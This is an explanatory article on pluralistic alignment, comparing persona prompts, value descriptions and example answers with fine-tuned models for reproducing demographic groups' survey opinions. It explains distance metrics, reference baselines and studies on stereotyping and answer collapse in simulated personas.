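# Can prompting match training? Persona prompts and in-context examples as baselines for pluralistic alignment

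## What is being compared, and how is a match with a group's values measured?

Pluralistic alignment is the effort to make an AI system reflect or serve a range of human values instead of one average preference. Developers usually shape a chatbot by collecting many people's judgements of its answers and training the model toward whatever those people prefer overall. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that this treats variation between people as noise. To address this, some researchers train the model further on survey answers or on the choices of particular people. Others leave the model as it is and change only the prompt, the text it is given, by naming a demographic group, describing what its members care about or adding examples of their past answers. Prompting usually costs far less, so it is the natural baseline, the simpler method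 that training has to beat. How close prompting comes to training depends on the task and, to a surprising degree, on how researchers measure a match with a group's values.

### Changing the prompt and changing the weights

Pollsters have asked people in many countries which matters more, a good democracy or a strong economy. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, report that 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy. When they put the same question to a chatbot model from the AI company Anthropic, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. That is far below the share in either country, and because the two shares differ, no single probability could match both.

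A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text. After a multiple-choice question, its probabilities for "A", "B" and so on form a distribution that researchers can compare with the percentages in a poll. The prompt (the text the model receives) and the weights (the internal numbers set by training) determine those probabilities, and researchers can change either one.

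Durmus and colleagues changed the prompt by starting each question with a sentence that asked how someone from a given country would respond. One question asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. Without the added sentence, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. With Russia named, the probability rose to 73.9%, but only about 31% of actual Russians chose that answer, roughly the same share as in the United States. The prompted model gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%, while 42% of Russians chose it. The prompt had a large effect, but it made the model greatly exaggerate Russian disapproval.

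Fine-tuning changes an existing model's weights by continuing its training on a smaller, specialised dataset. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) gave models a group label and a poll question, compared the models' answer probabilities with the group's real answers, and adjusted the weights to shrink the difference, using 3,229 questions in all. Their fine-tuned model still needs the group's name in its prompt. "Prompting versus training" is therefore a slightly misleading label, because both systems receive a prompt and the difference is that the fine-tuned one has been trained on such prompts.

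Another kind of training uses people's choices between chatbot responses. A person reads two responses to the same request and picks one, and a collection of such picks is called preference data. Developers use it to train a reward model, which scores how much people would prefer a given response. The scores can then guide a chatbot's training or select among its drafts. In a personalised reward model, the score depends on which person or group is judging. The prompting equivalent is a prompted judge, a general language model that is given information about a person and predicts which of two responses that person would pick. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) compare the two approaches in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They score both by pairwise accuracy, the fraction of a person's real choices that the system predicts correctly, which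 would be about 50% for random guessing.

### Three meanings of "pluralistic"

Sorensen and colleagues separate three things that people might want from a pluralistic model, and a good answer looks different under each.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of views a public considers acceptable. The roadmap calls an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A response is Overton-pluralistic when it contains all the reasonable answers. On democracy and the economy, such a response would be a paragraph that makes the case for each side, and it would not need percentages.

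Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to adopt a specified perspective on request. Given a question and an attribute, such as a religion, a moral theory or a nationality, the model should produce a response that faithfully reflects the attribute. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also treats personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism, with a single user's values as the attribute.

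Distributional pluralism means that the model should give each answer as often as a reference population does. A model representing Russia, for example, would choose the economy in about 83 of 100 runs.

Most survey experiments mix steering with proportions by naming a group in the prompt and then comparing whole distributions. A model can match a group's most common answer and still get the proportions wrong. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that one OpenAI model of the time put more than 99% of its probability on approval of Joe Biden. Approval was the most common view among Democrats, so a test of the most common answer would count the model as correct. But it represents Democrats as a group badly, because it gives almost no probability to the views of those who disagreed.

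Because the three aims differ, some papers measure each one differently, and a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the others. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) combines a large model with six smaller ones trained on politically distinct news and social media. It tests Overton pluralism by counting how many relevant values appear in a response, steering by checking whether the model makes the right choice, and distributional pluralism by measuring the distance between distributions.

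Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that each aim has its own hazard. Someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable. Steering a model toward a broadly defined group risks stereotyping its members, and a model that matches a population will repeat its harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are.

### The data behind the tests

Much of the evidence comes from a few datasets. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions and the answers of 60 US demographic groups. Their steering experiments used only 500 highly contentious questions and 22 groups, among them Republicans, Southerners and Jewish Americans, and later papers often mean this smaller set by "OpinionQA". Each group is defined by one trait. Combinations such as women aged 30 to 49 are rarer in this kind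 of test because every added trait shrinks the group and makes its percentages noisier, as Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) explain in *SimBench*.

GlobalOpinionQA, from Durmus and colleagues, does the same for countries. Of its 2,556 questions, 2,203 come from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs around the world. Researchers also use the World Values Survey directly because it provides individual respondents' answers. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), for instance, turns each respondent into a persona, has the model answer as that persona, and averages the results into a prediction for the country. Because the two collections overlap, personas built from the World Values Survey can end up being tested on the data they came from. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language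 Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) prevents this in one of its GlobalOpinionQA tests by removing the World Values Survey questions.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) records people's reactions to chatbots instead of poll answers. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants first gave their demographics and described their values in their own words. They then wrote an opening message on a topic of their choice, received up to four responses from different models, and rated each on a slider scored from 1 to 100. PRISM is useful for comparing kinds of prompt because it includes each participant's demographics, value description and past choices. However, all participants spoke English, and the sample leans White, Western and educated.

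### Four ways to score a prediction

Let p(i) be the share of a group that chose option i, q(i) the model's probability for option i, and N the number of options.

**Top-answer accuracy** is the fraction of questions on which the same option has the largest q(i) and the largest p(i). It ignores everything else about the two distributions.

**Total variation distance** adds up the errors and halves the sum:

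TV = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|

Total variation distance is the smallest share of respondents who would have to change their answer to turn one distribution into the other, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap.

**Jensen-Shannon distance** compares both distributions with their midpoint, m(i) = ½(p(i) + q(i)):

JS = √( ½ Σ p(i) log₂(p(i)/m(i)) + ½ Σ q(i) log₂(q(i)/m(i)) )

The distance also runs from 0 to 1 when logarithms are in base 2. Durmus and colleagues report one minus the distance, so a higher score means a closer match.

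**Wasserstein distance** takes account of the order of the options. Let P(i) be the share of the group choosing option i or any option before it, and define Q(i) in the same way for the model. Then

W = (1/(N − 1)) Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

This is the smallest total movement of probability along the scale needed to turn one distribution into the other. Dividing by N − 1, the length of the scale, keeps the result between 0 and 1. Santurkar and colleagues chose it because poll options usually have an order. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that answers "not at all", but total variation gives both the same score.

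Suppose a poll asks how worried people are about crime, and 60% of a group answer "very", 10% "somewhat", 20% "not too" and 10% "not at all".

| Prediction | Very | Somewhat | Not too | Not at all | Top answer | TV | JS | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | right | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Second model | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 | right | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Everything on "very" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | right | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
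| Uniform guess | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | tie | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Both models put 20 percentage points too few on "very". The first model adds those points to the next option, while the second adds them to the last. Wasserstein distance (W) compares running totals, which for the group are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The first model's are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, which differ from the group's only at the first step, so W is 0.2 divided by 3, or 0.07. The second model's are 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, which differ by 0.2 at three steps, so W is 0.6 divided by 3, or 0.20. The second model's error is therefore three times as large by Wasserstein distance, but both models get the same score on the other measures.

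The third prediction is more worrying because it gets the top answer right, and so has perfect accuracy, yet it scores worse than a blind guess on every distance. Something similar happens with real polls. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) scored an imaginary forecaster that always puts all the probability on the group's true most common answer. Its total variation distance was about 0.71, against 0.363 for a uniform guess.

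Wasserstein distance also has a weakness, because it requires the answer options to have an order and treats every step between them as equal. The question about unmarried sex includes the options "not a moral issue" and "depends on the situation", which have no clear place in an order, so total variation or Jensen-Shannon distance makes more sense there. The choice of distance can change which method scores better. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) reports both total variation and Wasserstein distance. On one of its surveys, personas that a model wrote from people's shopping histories did as well as giving no information about the group, or very slightly better, by total variation (0.309 against 0.311), but clearly worse by Wasserstein distance (0.532 against 0.474).

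### Scores that share a name but not a scale

Published figures are hard to compare because papers calculate the same measures differently. *CultureBank* (2024) takes the square root in the Jensen-Shannon formula, while *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) does not, so a value of 0.04 in the second paper would be 0.2 in the first. Wasserstein distances also differ in scale. A distance divided by N − 1 can never exceed total variation, but the distances reported by Lee and colleagues always do, so they must be undivided. Comparing them directly with the divided distances of Santurkar and colleagues would make the models Lee and colleagues tested look much worse than they are.

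How a researcher extracts a distribution from a model matters at least as much as the distance formula. Researchers can read the model's probabilities for the answer letters, ask it to write a series of sample answers, or ask it to state percentages. Meister and colleagues compared these methods on several models. GPT-4's letter probabilities gave a total variation distance of 0.550, far worse than a uniform guess, while its stated percentages gave 0.229, far better than a uniform guess. In a side experiment, they told models the exact bias of a coin and asked for a flip. The models' probabilities for heads and tails were badly off, although the models could state the right figure. A study that reads only letter probabilities may therefore understate what prompting can do, especially when it compares prompting with a model whose letter probabilities have been corrected by training.

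### The two reference lines

A distance of 0.15 means little by itself, so researchers compare it with two reference values. The upper one is the distance for a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability and requires no knowledge of any group. On OpinionQA, Suh and colleagues report a Wasserstein distance of 0.178 for this guess. They call it an upper bound, but several methods do worse.

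The lower line estimates how far apart two samples of real people from the same group would be. Suh and colleagues resampled each group's respondents with replacement 1,000 times and measured each sample's distance from the original answers. The average distance was 0.031. A method could do better than that only by luck, because the poll itself is no more precise. The line is higher for smaller groups. It is 0.012 for White respondents and 0.089 for Muslims, who made up 0.7% of one of the polls, so a distance of 0.10 is a poor result for White respondents but close to the limit for Muslims.

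Hu and colleagues use the uniform guess as the baseline for their score on SimBench, a collection of 20 datasets of human answers and decisions. In outline, the score is 100 × (1 − the model's total variation distance ÷ the uniform guess's distance). A score of zero means the model does no better than the uniform guess, and 100 means a perfect match. The best of the 45 models they tested in 2025 scored 40.80, and ten scored below zero.

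Random guessing gives a pairwise accuracy of 50%, but the highest achievable accuracy is uncertain. Kirk and colleagues note that a single person's slider ratings contain noise, so even a perfect account of that person's values would fail to predict some of their choices.

### How much of the trained gain does a prompt recover?

With these pieces one can put a number on the central comparison. Take the distance at some starting point, the distance with the best prompt, and the distance after training. The share of the trained gain recovered is

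(start − prompted) / (start − trained)

At 100% the prompt does as well as training, at 0% it has no effect, and below 0% it makes the result worse. For accuracy, where higher is better, the order of both subtractions is reversed.

The share of training's gain that a prompt recovers depends on the starting point. Suppose the prompted model scores 0.14 and the trained one 0.10, where lower is better. The prompt has recovered 50% of the gain if the starting point is a uniform guess at 0.18, 33% if it is the same model without the group's name at 0.16, and 80% if it is an overconfident chatbot at 0.30. Starting points do differ this much. With an identical prompt, Suh and colleagues measured 0.173 for one small model and 0.308 for its chat version. The most informative starting point is usually the same model, given the question but no information about the group, and any quoted share should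 come with its starting point.

The choice of measure also affects the share of training's gain that prompting achieves. If the Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.3 for the starting model, 0.2 with prompting and 0.1 after training, the share is 50%. Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of the distance, gives 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, and the share rises to 62.5%. When training gains very little, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is mostly noise.

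Suh and colleagues report a "relative improvement" that looks similar, but its denominator is the gap between the prompted model and the line for real respondents. It measures the share of the prompted model's remaining error that training removes, not the share that prompting recovers.

### Where the studies disagree

Some studies find that persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a member of a group or as a described person, reproduce groups' answers poorly. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had a recent model, GPT-6-sol, answer eight two-option policy questions as 640 Korean personas. The personas' answers differed from those of real demographic groups by 29 percentage points on average. For the population as a whole, they were off by 31 points, whereas a 50–50 guess on every question would have been off by about 9. In *Assessing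 the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026) found no clear overall gain from personas on American World Values Survey data, and in many cases a significant loss.

Other results favour the prompt. Ryan and colleagues tested a mid-sized open model as a prompted judge on choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots. The prompt contained a persona and examples derived from each user's earlier picks. The judge correctly predicted 61.6% of choices, against 56.7% for the best of three earlier personalised reward models trained at the same size, though the margins of error are about four points or more. On PRISM, the best of those three did better than the prompted judge, at 58.2% against 55.2%. Ryan and colleagues got their best performance across the two datasets by combining the approaches,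 using the derived prompts with a reward model they had fine-tuned. The tables in *Modular Pluralism* also include cases where a single prompted model beats a routed mixture, which is a set of specialised models with a selector that picks one for each question.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the tasks were different. Jang and colleagues gave the model a profile and asked for a population's proportions, while Ryan and colleagues gave it a person's own past choices and asked for that person's next one. A prompt could easily fail at the first task and do well at the second. The disagreement is harder to resolve when the prompt and the training data carry comparable information about the same people. In those cases, the results depend on the people, the model and which of the measures above is used.

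## How well does naming a demographic group reproduce that group's opinions?

Naming a demographic group in the prompt usually moves a model's answers toward that group's, but the match is often poor, and sometimes a forecast that ignores the group would do better. The label contains no poll results, so it works only if the model has learned from its training text which opinions people in the group hold and how common each one is.

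### Three ways to name a group

Santurkar and colleagues tested three prompt formats, each of which puts different text before a poll question. For example, the group might be Democrats and the question might ask how worried people are about crime.

| Format | Text before the question about crime |
|---|---|
| Question and answer | A multiple-choice question about party, with "Democrat" filled in as the answer |
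| Biography | A sentence in the first person, such as "In politics, I consider myself a Democrat" |
| Instruction | "Answer the next question as if you were a Democrat" |

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, also describe a third-person version of the prompt, which lists the demographic details that "Person X" gave and then asks for that person's answer.

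All these formats rely on the model's associations with the label. People presumably write much more about Democrats' views on gun control than about their views on banks, and some of what they write about any group is caricature. A label can therefore strongly affect a model's answers even if the model hasn't learned the group's actual answers. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) measured how far personas' answers shifted after they read a briefing, then swapped only the party label. The swap changed the size of that shift by 0.38 points for personas whose other traits were typical of Democrats, but by only 0.13 points for those with typically Republican traits.

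A model's country of origin does not seem to guarantee better knowledge of that country. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested small models from the United States, Poland and China on 63 personas from three countries, and none did best on its home population. The largest error was the Chinese model's distance from Chinese respondents, but that model was also the smallest of the three, so its size may be part of the reason.

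### What the label adds by itself

In an early test in 2023, Santurkar and colleagues prompted models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs to answer as members of 22 American groups. Most of the models moved only modestly closer to the groups' opinions. The improvement was similar across groups, so groups that a model represented badly without the prompt still lagged behind the others. The scoring was also generous, because for each question it used whichever of three prompt formats came closest to the group's real answers, and someone without the poll results could not know which to pick.

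Those models are obsolete, but Lee and colleagues found a similar result with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic. They used five sets of questions and asked the model what percentage of each demographic group would choose each answer. The prompt included either no context, the country, one trait of the group (such as "You are male"), or a set of fuller personas that the model had written for the group. The table gives total variation distances, so lower is better.

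| Questions | No context | Country | One trait | Model-written personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (US) | 0.169 | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.160 |
| OpinionQA, wave 26 | 0.189 | 0.173 | 0.178 | 0.190 |
| OpinionQA, wave 29 | 0.171 | 0.139 | 0.130 | 0.157 |
| Social-science experiment 1 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.323 | 0.330 |
| Social-science experiment 2 | 0.241 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.191 |

Naming the trait worked better than giving no context in four of the five sets, but naming the country alone did about as well, and the two columns never differ by more than 0.009. Most of the benefit seems to come from telling the model which population the question is about, with very little from naming the group. The fuller personas beat the single trait only once.

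### The simulated Korean citizens

Jang and colleagues got a much worse result when they simulated Korean citizens with a current model, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. They used 640 personas from a published collection based on the Korean census, with four for every combination of sex, age band, education and region. Each persona also had a short life story. The questions came from two national surveys, one about the environment with 3,008 respondents and one about the low birth rate with 2,800. They listed the two positions for each question in random order and without letters, since models can favour an option because of its place or label.

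The gap between the personas and real demographic groups averaged 29 percentage points and was large for every group, ranging from 21 points for the best-matched to 40 for the worst. The personas also gave nearly unanimous answers to many questions. For instance, all the female personas preferred flexible working hours to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 69% of real women.

Jang and colleagues removed parts of the persona step by step to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the percentage choosing the first of the two positions on four of the eight questions, and the average gap over all eight.

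| Question | No persona | "Korean citizen" | Demographics only | Full persona | Real survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt to climate change first, or expand renewables first | 1 | 19 | 89 | 97 | 70 |
| Fund renewable energy, or recycling technology | 100 | 100 | 76 | 12 | 51 |
| Flexible work, or higher parental-leave pay | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| Tax breaks for families, or cash | 0 | 0 | 15 | 11 | 56 |
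| Average gap, all eight questions | 41 | 39 | 30 | 31 | |

Telling the model that it was a Korean citizen barely helped. Adding demographics reduced the gap by nine points. Adding the life story slightly increased the gap, even though it changed the answers a great deal. Support for renewable energy, for example, fell from 76% to 12% when the prompt included the story.

The personas also failed to show which groups favoured a position more. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between pairs of groups. The personas matched the direction of the real difference in 49, reversed it in 51 and tied in 10. Many of the real differences were small enough to be partly survey noise, but the personas did no better on the 39 comparisons with a real difference of more than five points, matching 14 and reversing 19. On one question, 88% of married personas and 60% of single ones preferred more childcare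 services to a better curriculum. Among real respondents, single people were slightly more likely than married people to prefer childcare, by 62% to 55%.

The result held under several changes to the set-up. With the original questionnaires, which had more answer options, the gap was 31 points. Six models had gaps of 23 to 31 points, and none got the direction right in more than 51 of the 110 comparisons. A smaller test with American personas and five Pew questions gave a gap of 33 points.

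Most of the personas' 29-point error came from misjudging Koreans in general rather than the differences between groups. In the published results, the real groups differ from the national figure by only about 4 points on average, so a forecaster who used the national figures for every group would have had about one-seventh of the personas' error. The study also collected a single choice from each persona and never asked the model to estimate percentages, so it tests a common way of using personas more than the model's knowledge of Korea.

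### Separating the causes

Three different problems can make a persona prompt fail: demographics may say little about people's opinions, the model may exaggerate what they do say, and its answers may collapse onto one option. A standard result in statistics helps to separate them. The variance of people's answers, which measures how spread out they are, is the sum of two parts:

total variance = variance between the average answers of different profiles + average variance among people with the same profile

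R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that their profiles explain. It ranges from 0, where a person's profile doesn't help predict their answer, to 1, where the profile determines it.

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured both parts using 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They gave two models each person's profile, which included values as well as demographics, and the models answered 15 attitude questions that the person had also answered. In the table, the variance of the real answers is set to 1. The models' values in the last two columns are approximate and follow from the published figures by simple arithmetic.

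| | Variance linked to the profile | Remaining variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

All three problems appear here. The profile accounts for only 0.19 of the variance among real people, but in the models' responses it accounts for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much (exaggeration). The variety among similar people shrinks from 0.81 to 0.27 or less (collapse). These two faults are separate, since Gemini exaggerated more and GPT-5-mini had less variety.

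### Demographics predict little about a person

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) examines ten datasets in which people judged texts, for example by rating how toxic a post was. It uses regression to estimate how much of the variation in the ratings came from the raters' recorded characteristics, mostly demographics but sometimes attitudes or habits. The share was below 10% in nine datasets and 10.6% in the other. Much more of the variation came from the texts themselves.

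No prompt can extract information that a profile does not contain. Hu and Collier showed this with 21 questions from a 2012 American election survey, each paired with a shorter and a longer list of facts about the respondent. They compared the R² of a regression on those facts with the R² of a language model given the same facts in its prompt. The two rose together, and one of the best models, with 70 billion parameters, captured 81% of what the regression did. But where the regression's R² was below 0.1, the model's often fell to zero.

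An accuracy figure for individuals means little without a comparison such as regression. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four models against a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On American attitudes, the best model only tied with the table. On the World Values Survey, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than this kind of baseline. The baseline has a large advantage because it is built from real answers to the same questions, but the comparison shows that the models were not using all the information in the demographics.

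When demographics only weakly predict opinions, it is hard to predict an individual's answers, but a model can still match a group's proportions. If age hardly affects an opinion, the right percentages for every age group are close to the national ones. This should make the task easier, because a model that knows the national figure is already nearly right for each group. Weak demographic effects therefore cannot explain why the Korean personas were 29 points off.

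### Models exaggerate the differences between groups

In Chen and colleagues' study, political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The second figure reflects both exaggerated differences between groups and too little variation within them, because either one raises R², the share of variation explained. The gaps between group averages measure the exaggeration more directly, and the models inflated those gaps two- to fourfold.

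Newer models still seem to have this problem. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gave three models the demographics, party and ideology of American respondents. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as it does among real people. Answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were also 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated, as if every persona took its party's position on everything. GPT-6.1-Sol, a more recent OpenAI model, was the most extreme on every measure, but it answered all the questions for a persona at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

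Less detailed personas reduce the exaggeration, but they do not reliably match real opinions. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) measured how much more warmth simulated Americans expressed toward their own party than toward the other one. With full personas, GPT-4o-mini made this gap larger than in real survey data. Removing party, voting behaviour and other details shrank the gap until it was smaller than the real one. An intermediate level of detail would presumably match the data, but a researcher would need to know the real gap to find that level.

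The stereotypes that personas exaggerate can also be wrong. On the childcare question in the Korean study, single and married people differed by seven points, while the personas differed by 28 points in the opposite direction.

### Answers collapse onto one option

Running the same persona many times recovers little of the range of views within its group. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) ran GPT-4o 50 times on each of 100 combinations of a persona and an OpinionQA question. In 57% of the combinations, the answer was the same every time. Suchecki and Florès found that GPT-5-mini's variation from run to run was only 12% of the variation among real people that their profiles don't explain.

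A real person would also give much the same answer if asked repeatedly, so consistency within one persona is not necessarily wrong. But similar personas also agree with each other more often than similar people do. In the Korean study, when the model saw the original questionnaires and picked its top two options, two personas of the same sex, age, education and region chose the same pair 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real people matched on those traits. If 61% of a group favour a policy and every persona gives the majority answer, simulated support is 100%.

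Collapse should push answers toward the side that most people take, which could explain the results on five of the eight questions in that study. It does not explain the other three, where most personas took the side that a minority of Koreans support.

Asking a model for the population's percentages avoids much of the collapse. Jang, Kim and Lee compared 100 personas answering one at a time with a single request for the American population's percentages. The personas' combined answers had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real poll, compared with 0.22 for the single request. Drawing the personas from the actual respondents to each question did not help (0.48). Rewording the question and reordering the options between calls reduced the personas' distance to 0.36, which may be useful when a simulation needs an answer from each persona. These results show that answers from individual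 personas can greatly understate how accurately a model can estimate public opinion. However, the single request covered the whole country, so it does not prove that models can estimate a demographic group's percentages equally well.

The training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot appears to make collapse worse. When Jang, Kim and Lee asked successive versions of one open model to produce answers in given proportions, the error grew at every stage of that training, from 0.24 to 0.44.

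### Where persona prompts work

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known positive result. It used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model without a chatbot's later training. For each respondent in three American election surveys, the model was given a first-person biography and completed a sentence about how that person had voted for president. Its completions matched the real votes 85% of the time in 2012, 87% in 2016 and 89% in 2020, even though its training data ended in 2019, before the last of these elections. The overall vote shares were also fairly close. For example, Mitt Romney's 2012 share was 39.1% in the model's completions and 40.4% in the survey.

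The biographies included each person's party and ideology, which explains much of this success. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans, but only 53% to 62% for people with no party leaning, where random guessing would get 50%. Voting is also about the most favourable topic a researcher could choose. Hu and Collier found that facts about a person, including political attitudes, explain about 72% of the variation in the 2012 presidential vote, far more than in any of their text-rating datasets. A vote is also a choice between two well-known options that people write about constantly.

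Argyle and colleagues also tested a wider range of survey questions by giving GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven questions and asking it to predict the twelfth. Answers were about as strongly related in the simulated data as in the real data, with no general exaggeration. This differs from the results for newer chatbots. GPT-3's lack of chatbot training may be one reason, but the prompts were also much more detailed.

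Topic matters in Korea too. Jang and colleagues built 498 further personas from real people surveyed in 2017 about whether to finish two nuclear reactors, this time including party in the profiles. When two groups differed by more than five points, the models usually identified which was more in favour. They still estimated the percentages badly, with support for finishing the reactors ranging from 29% to 89% depending on the model, compared with a real figure of 57%.

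*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence about current models. It tested Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on recent European opinion surveys, giving them the national result for each question and asking them to adjust it for a named group. On 382 group differences too large to be sampling noise, the models scored 79% to 83% for direction, with half credit when they left the national figure unchanged. When they adjusted the figure, they moved it in the right direction 87–88% of the time. Imam's company sells a competing model, so Imam had no incentive to make Claude look good.

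The results differ greatly from those of the Korean study, but so did the tests. Imam's models predicted percentages instead of single choices and were scored only on clear differences. They also started from the national figure, so they could not make the kind of error that reduced accuracy most in the Korean study. Their predictions had an average total variation distance of about 0.06, while repeating the national figure for every group gave 0.072 across the wider set of surveys. The models' predictions clearly reflected some information about the groups, but the national figure was already close enough to leave little room for improvement.

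Persona prompts seem to work better for groups whose views are common in the training text, although the evidence is patchy. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, cite work on Singapore in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. When they tested GPT-5.4 on 2,012 Singaporean respondents, average opinions were moderately accurate but too uniform. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) similarly reports that personas brought the overall distribution of answers closer to the real one than giving no context did, but were still unreliable for individuals.

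### What a better model could change

Collapse is the easiest of the three problems to fix. Asking for percentages already avoids much of it, and developers could also train models to produce varied answers when a task calls for them. This training would most help simulations that need separate answers from thousands of personas.

Exaggeration should be fixable too, because a model could learn the true size of a group difference. Greater model size and general ability have not been enough so far. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one, and GPT-6.1-Sol was the worst of its three. Imam's results suggest that the strongest models often get the direction of a group difference right but can still badly exaggerate its size. Real poll figures in the prompt can help by giving the model a sensible starting point.

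Demographics only weakly predict an individual's opinions because people in the same group differ, and no model can change that. If 60% of women over 50 in a town support a new road, the best possible guess about one of them, given only that information, is right 60% of the time. A better model might learn the 60% figure, but it would need more information about the woman to guess more accurately.

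## How much do value descriptions and example answers add to a prompt?

Adding descriptions of people's values or samples of their past answers to a prompt usually improves on demographic labels alone, but the gain depends heavily on how closely the added information relates to the question. A group's real answers to similar questions are the most dependable addition. Value descriptions can also be very informative, but models often use them badly when the descriptions list many values.

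### From a label to a long record

The table shows five kinds of information a prompt could include about one invented person. The new question is whether her town should spend more on buses.

| Kind of information | What the prompt might contain |
|---|---|
| Label | She is a 58-year-old Republican woman |
| Value description | She values thrift and self-reliance, and feels a duty to help her neighbours |
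| A few past answers | "Taxes are too high": agree. "I trust the police": agree. "Schools should teach more history": disagree |
| Retrieved answers | "Older people need better ways to get around": strongly agree. "The town should repair roads before building new ones": agree |
| Persona from a long history | A paragraph that a model wrote after reading 150 of her answers: "Wary of federal spending, but willing to pay for local services that she can see working..." |

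Retrieved answers are past answers that a program selects because their questions resemble the new one. When the target is a group instead of a person, the examples are usually percentages, such as "62% of Republicans agreed".

A persona label takes almost no effort to write, but value descriptions and example answers require someone to have asked the person or group something first. Using them therefore means collecting data before predicting opinions.

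### Value descriptions written from past ratings

People rarely supply a description of their own values, so *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write one. The encoder, an ordinary prompted model, reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model, the decoder, reads this description and a new question, then predicts the person's rating. If the description captures what matters about the person, the decoder's predictions should improve.

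To find out how much each kind of information helps, they trained separate decoders with no information about the rater, with demographics, with the value description, and with the past ratings themselves. Each decoder learned from half of the raters and was tested on the other half. Its loss on a question is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the rating the person actually chose. The usable information in a description is then

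usable information = average loss without the description − average loss with it

Suppose the decoder typically gives the right rating a probability of 0.50 with no information about the person, 0.60 with the value description, and 0.64 with the past ratings. The losses in bits are 1.00, 0.74 and 0.64. The description provides 0.26 bits of usable information and the ratings provide 0.36, so the description keeps about 74% of the usable information in the ratings.

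In the real experiments, descriptions written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept over 70% of the information in the example answers on all four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic chatbot responses and moral judgements. The raters in the moral judgements dataset were individual values, rights and duties rather than people. Descriptions also carried more information than a full set of demographics in four of the five datasets that recorded demographics, though two of those five were small and gave noisy results.

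OpinionQA was the exception. Its demographics include political affiliation, which predicts answers to political questions well. The value descriptions seem to have picked up much of the same information. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted respondents into clusters that shared a description, one cluster was almost entirely conservative and another mostly liberal, although the encoder was not given anyone's political affiliation. Just two clusters kept 51% of the usable information. On toxicity, the clusters cut across every demographic group and mainly separated people who tolerate offensive language from people who don't, a distinction that a demographic label could not have supplied.

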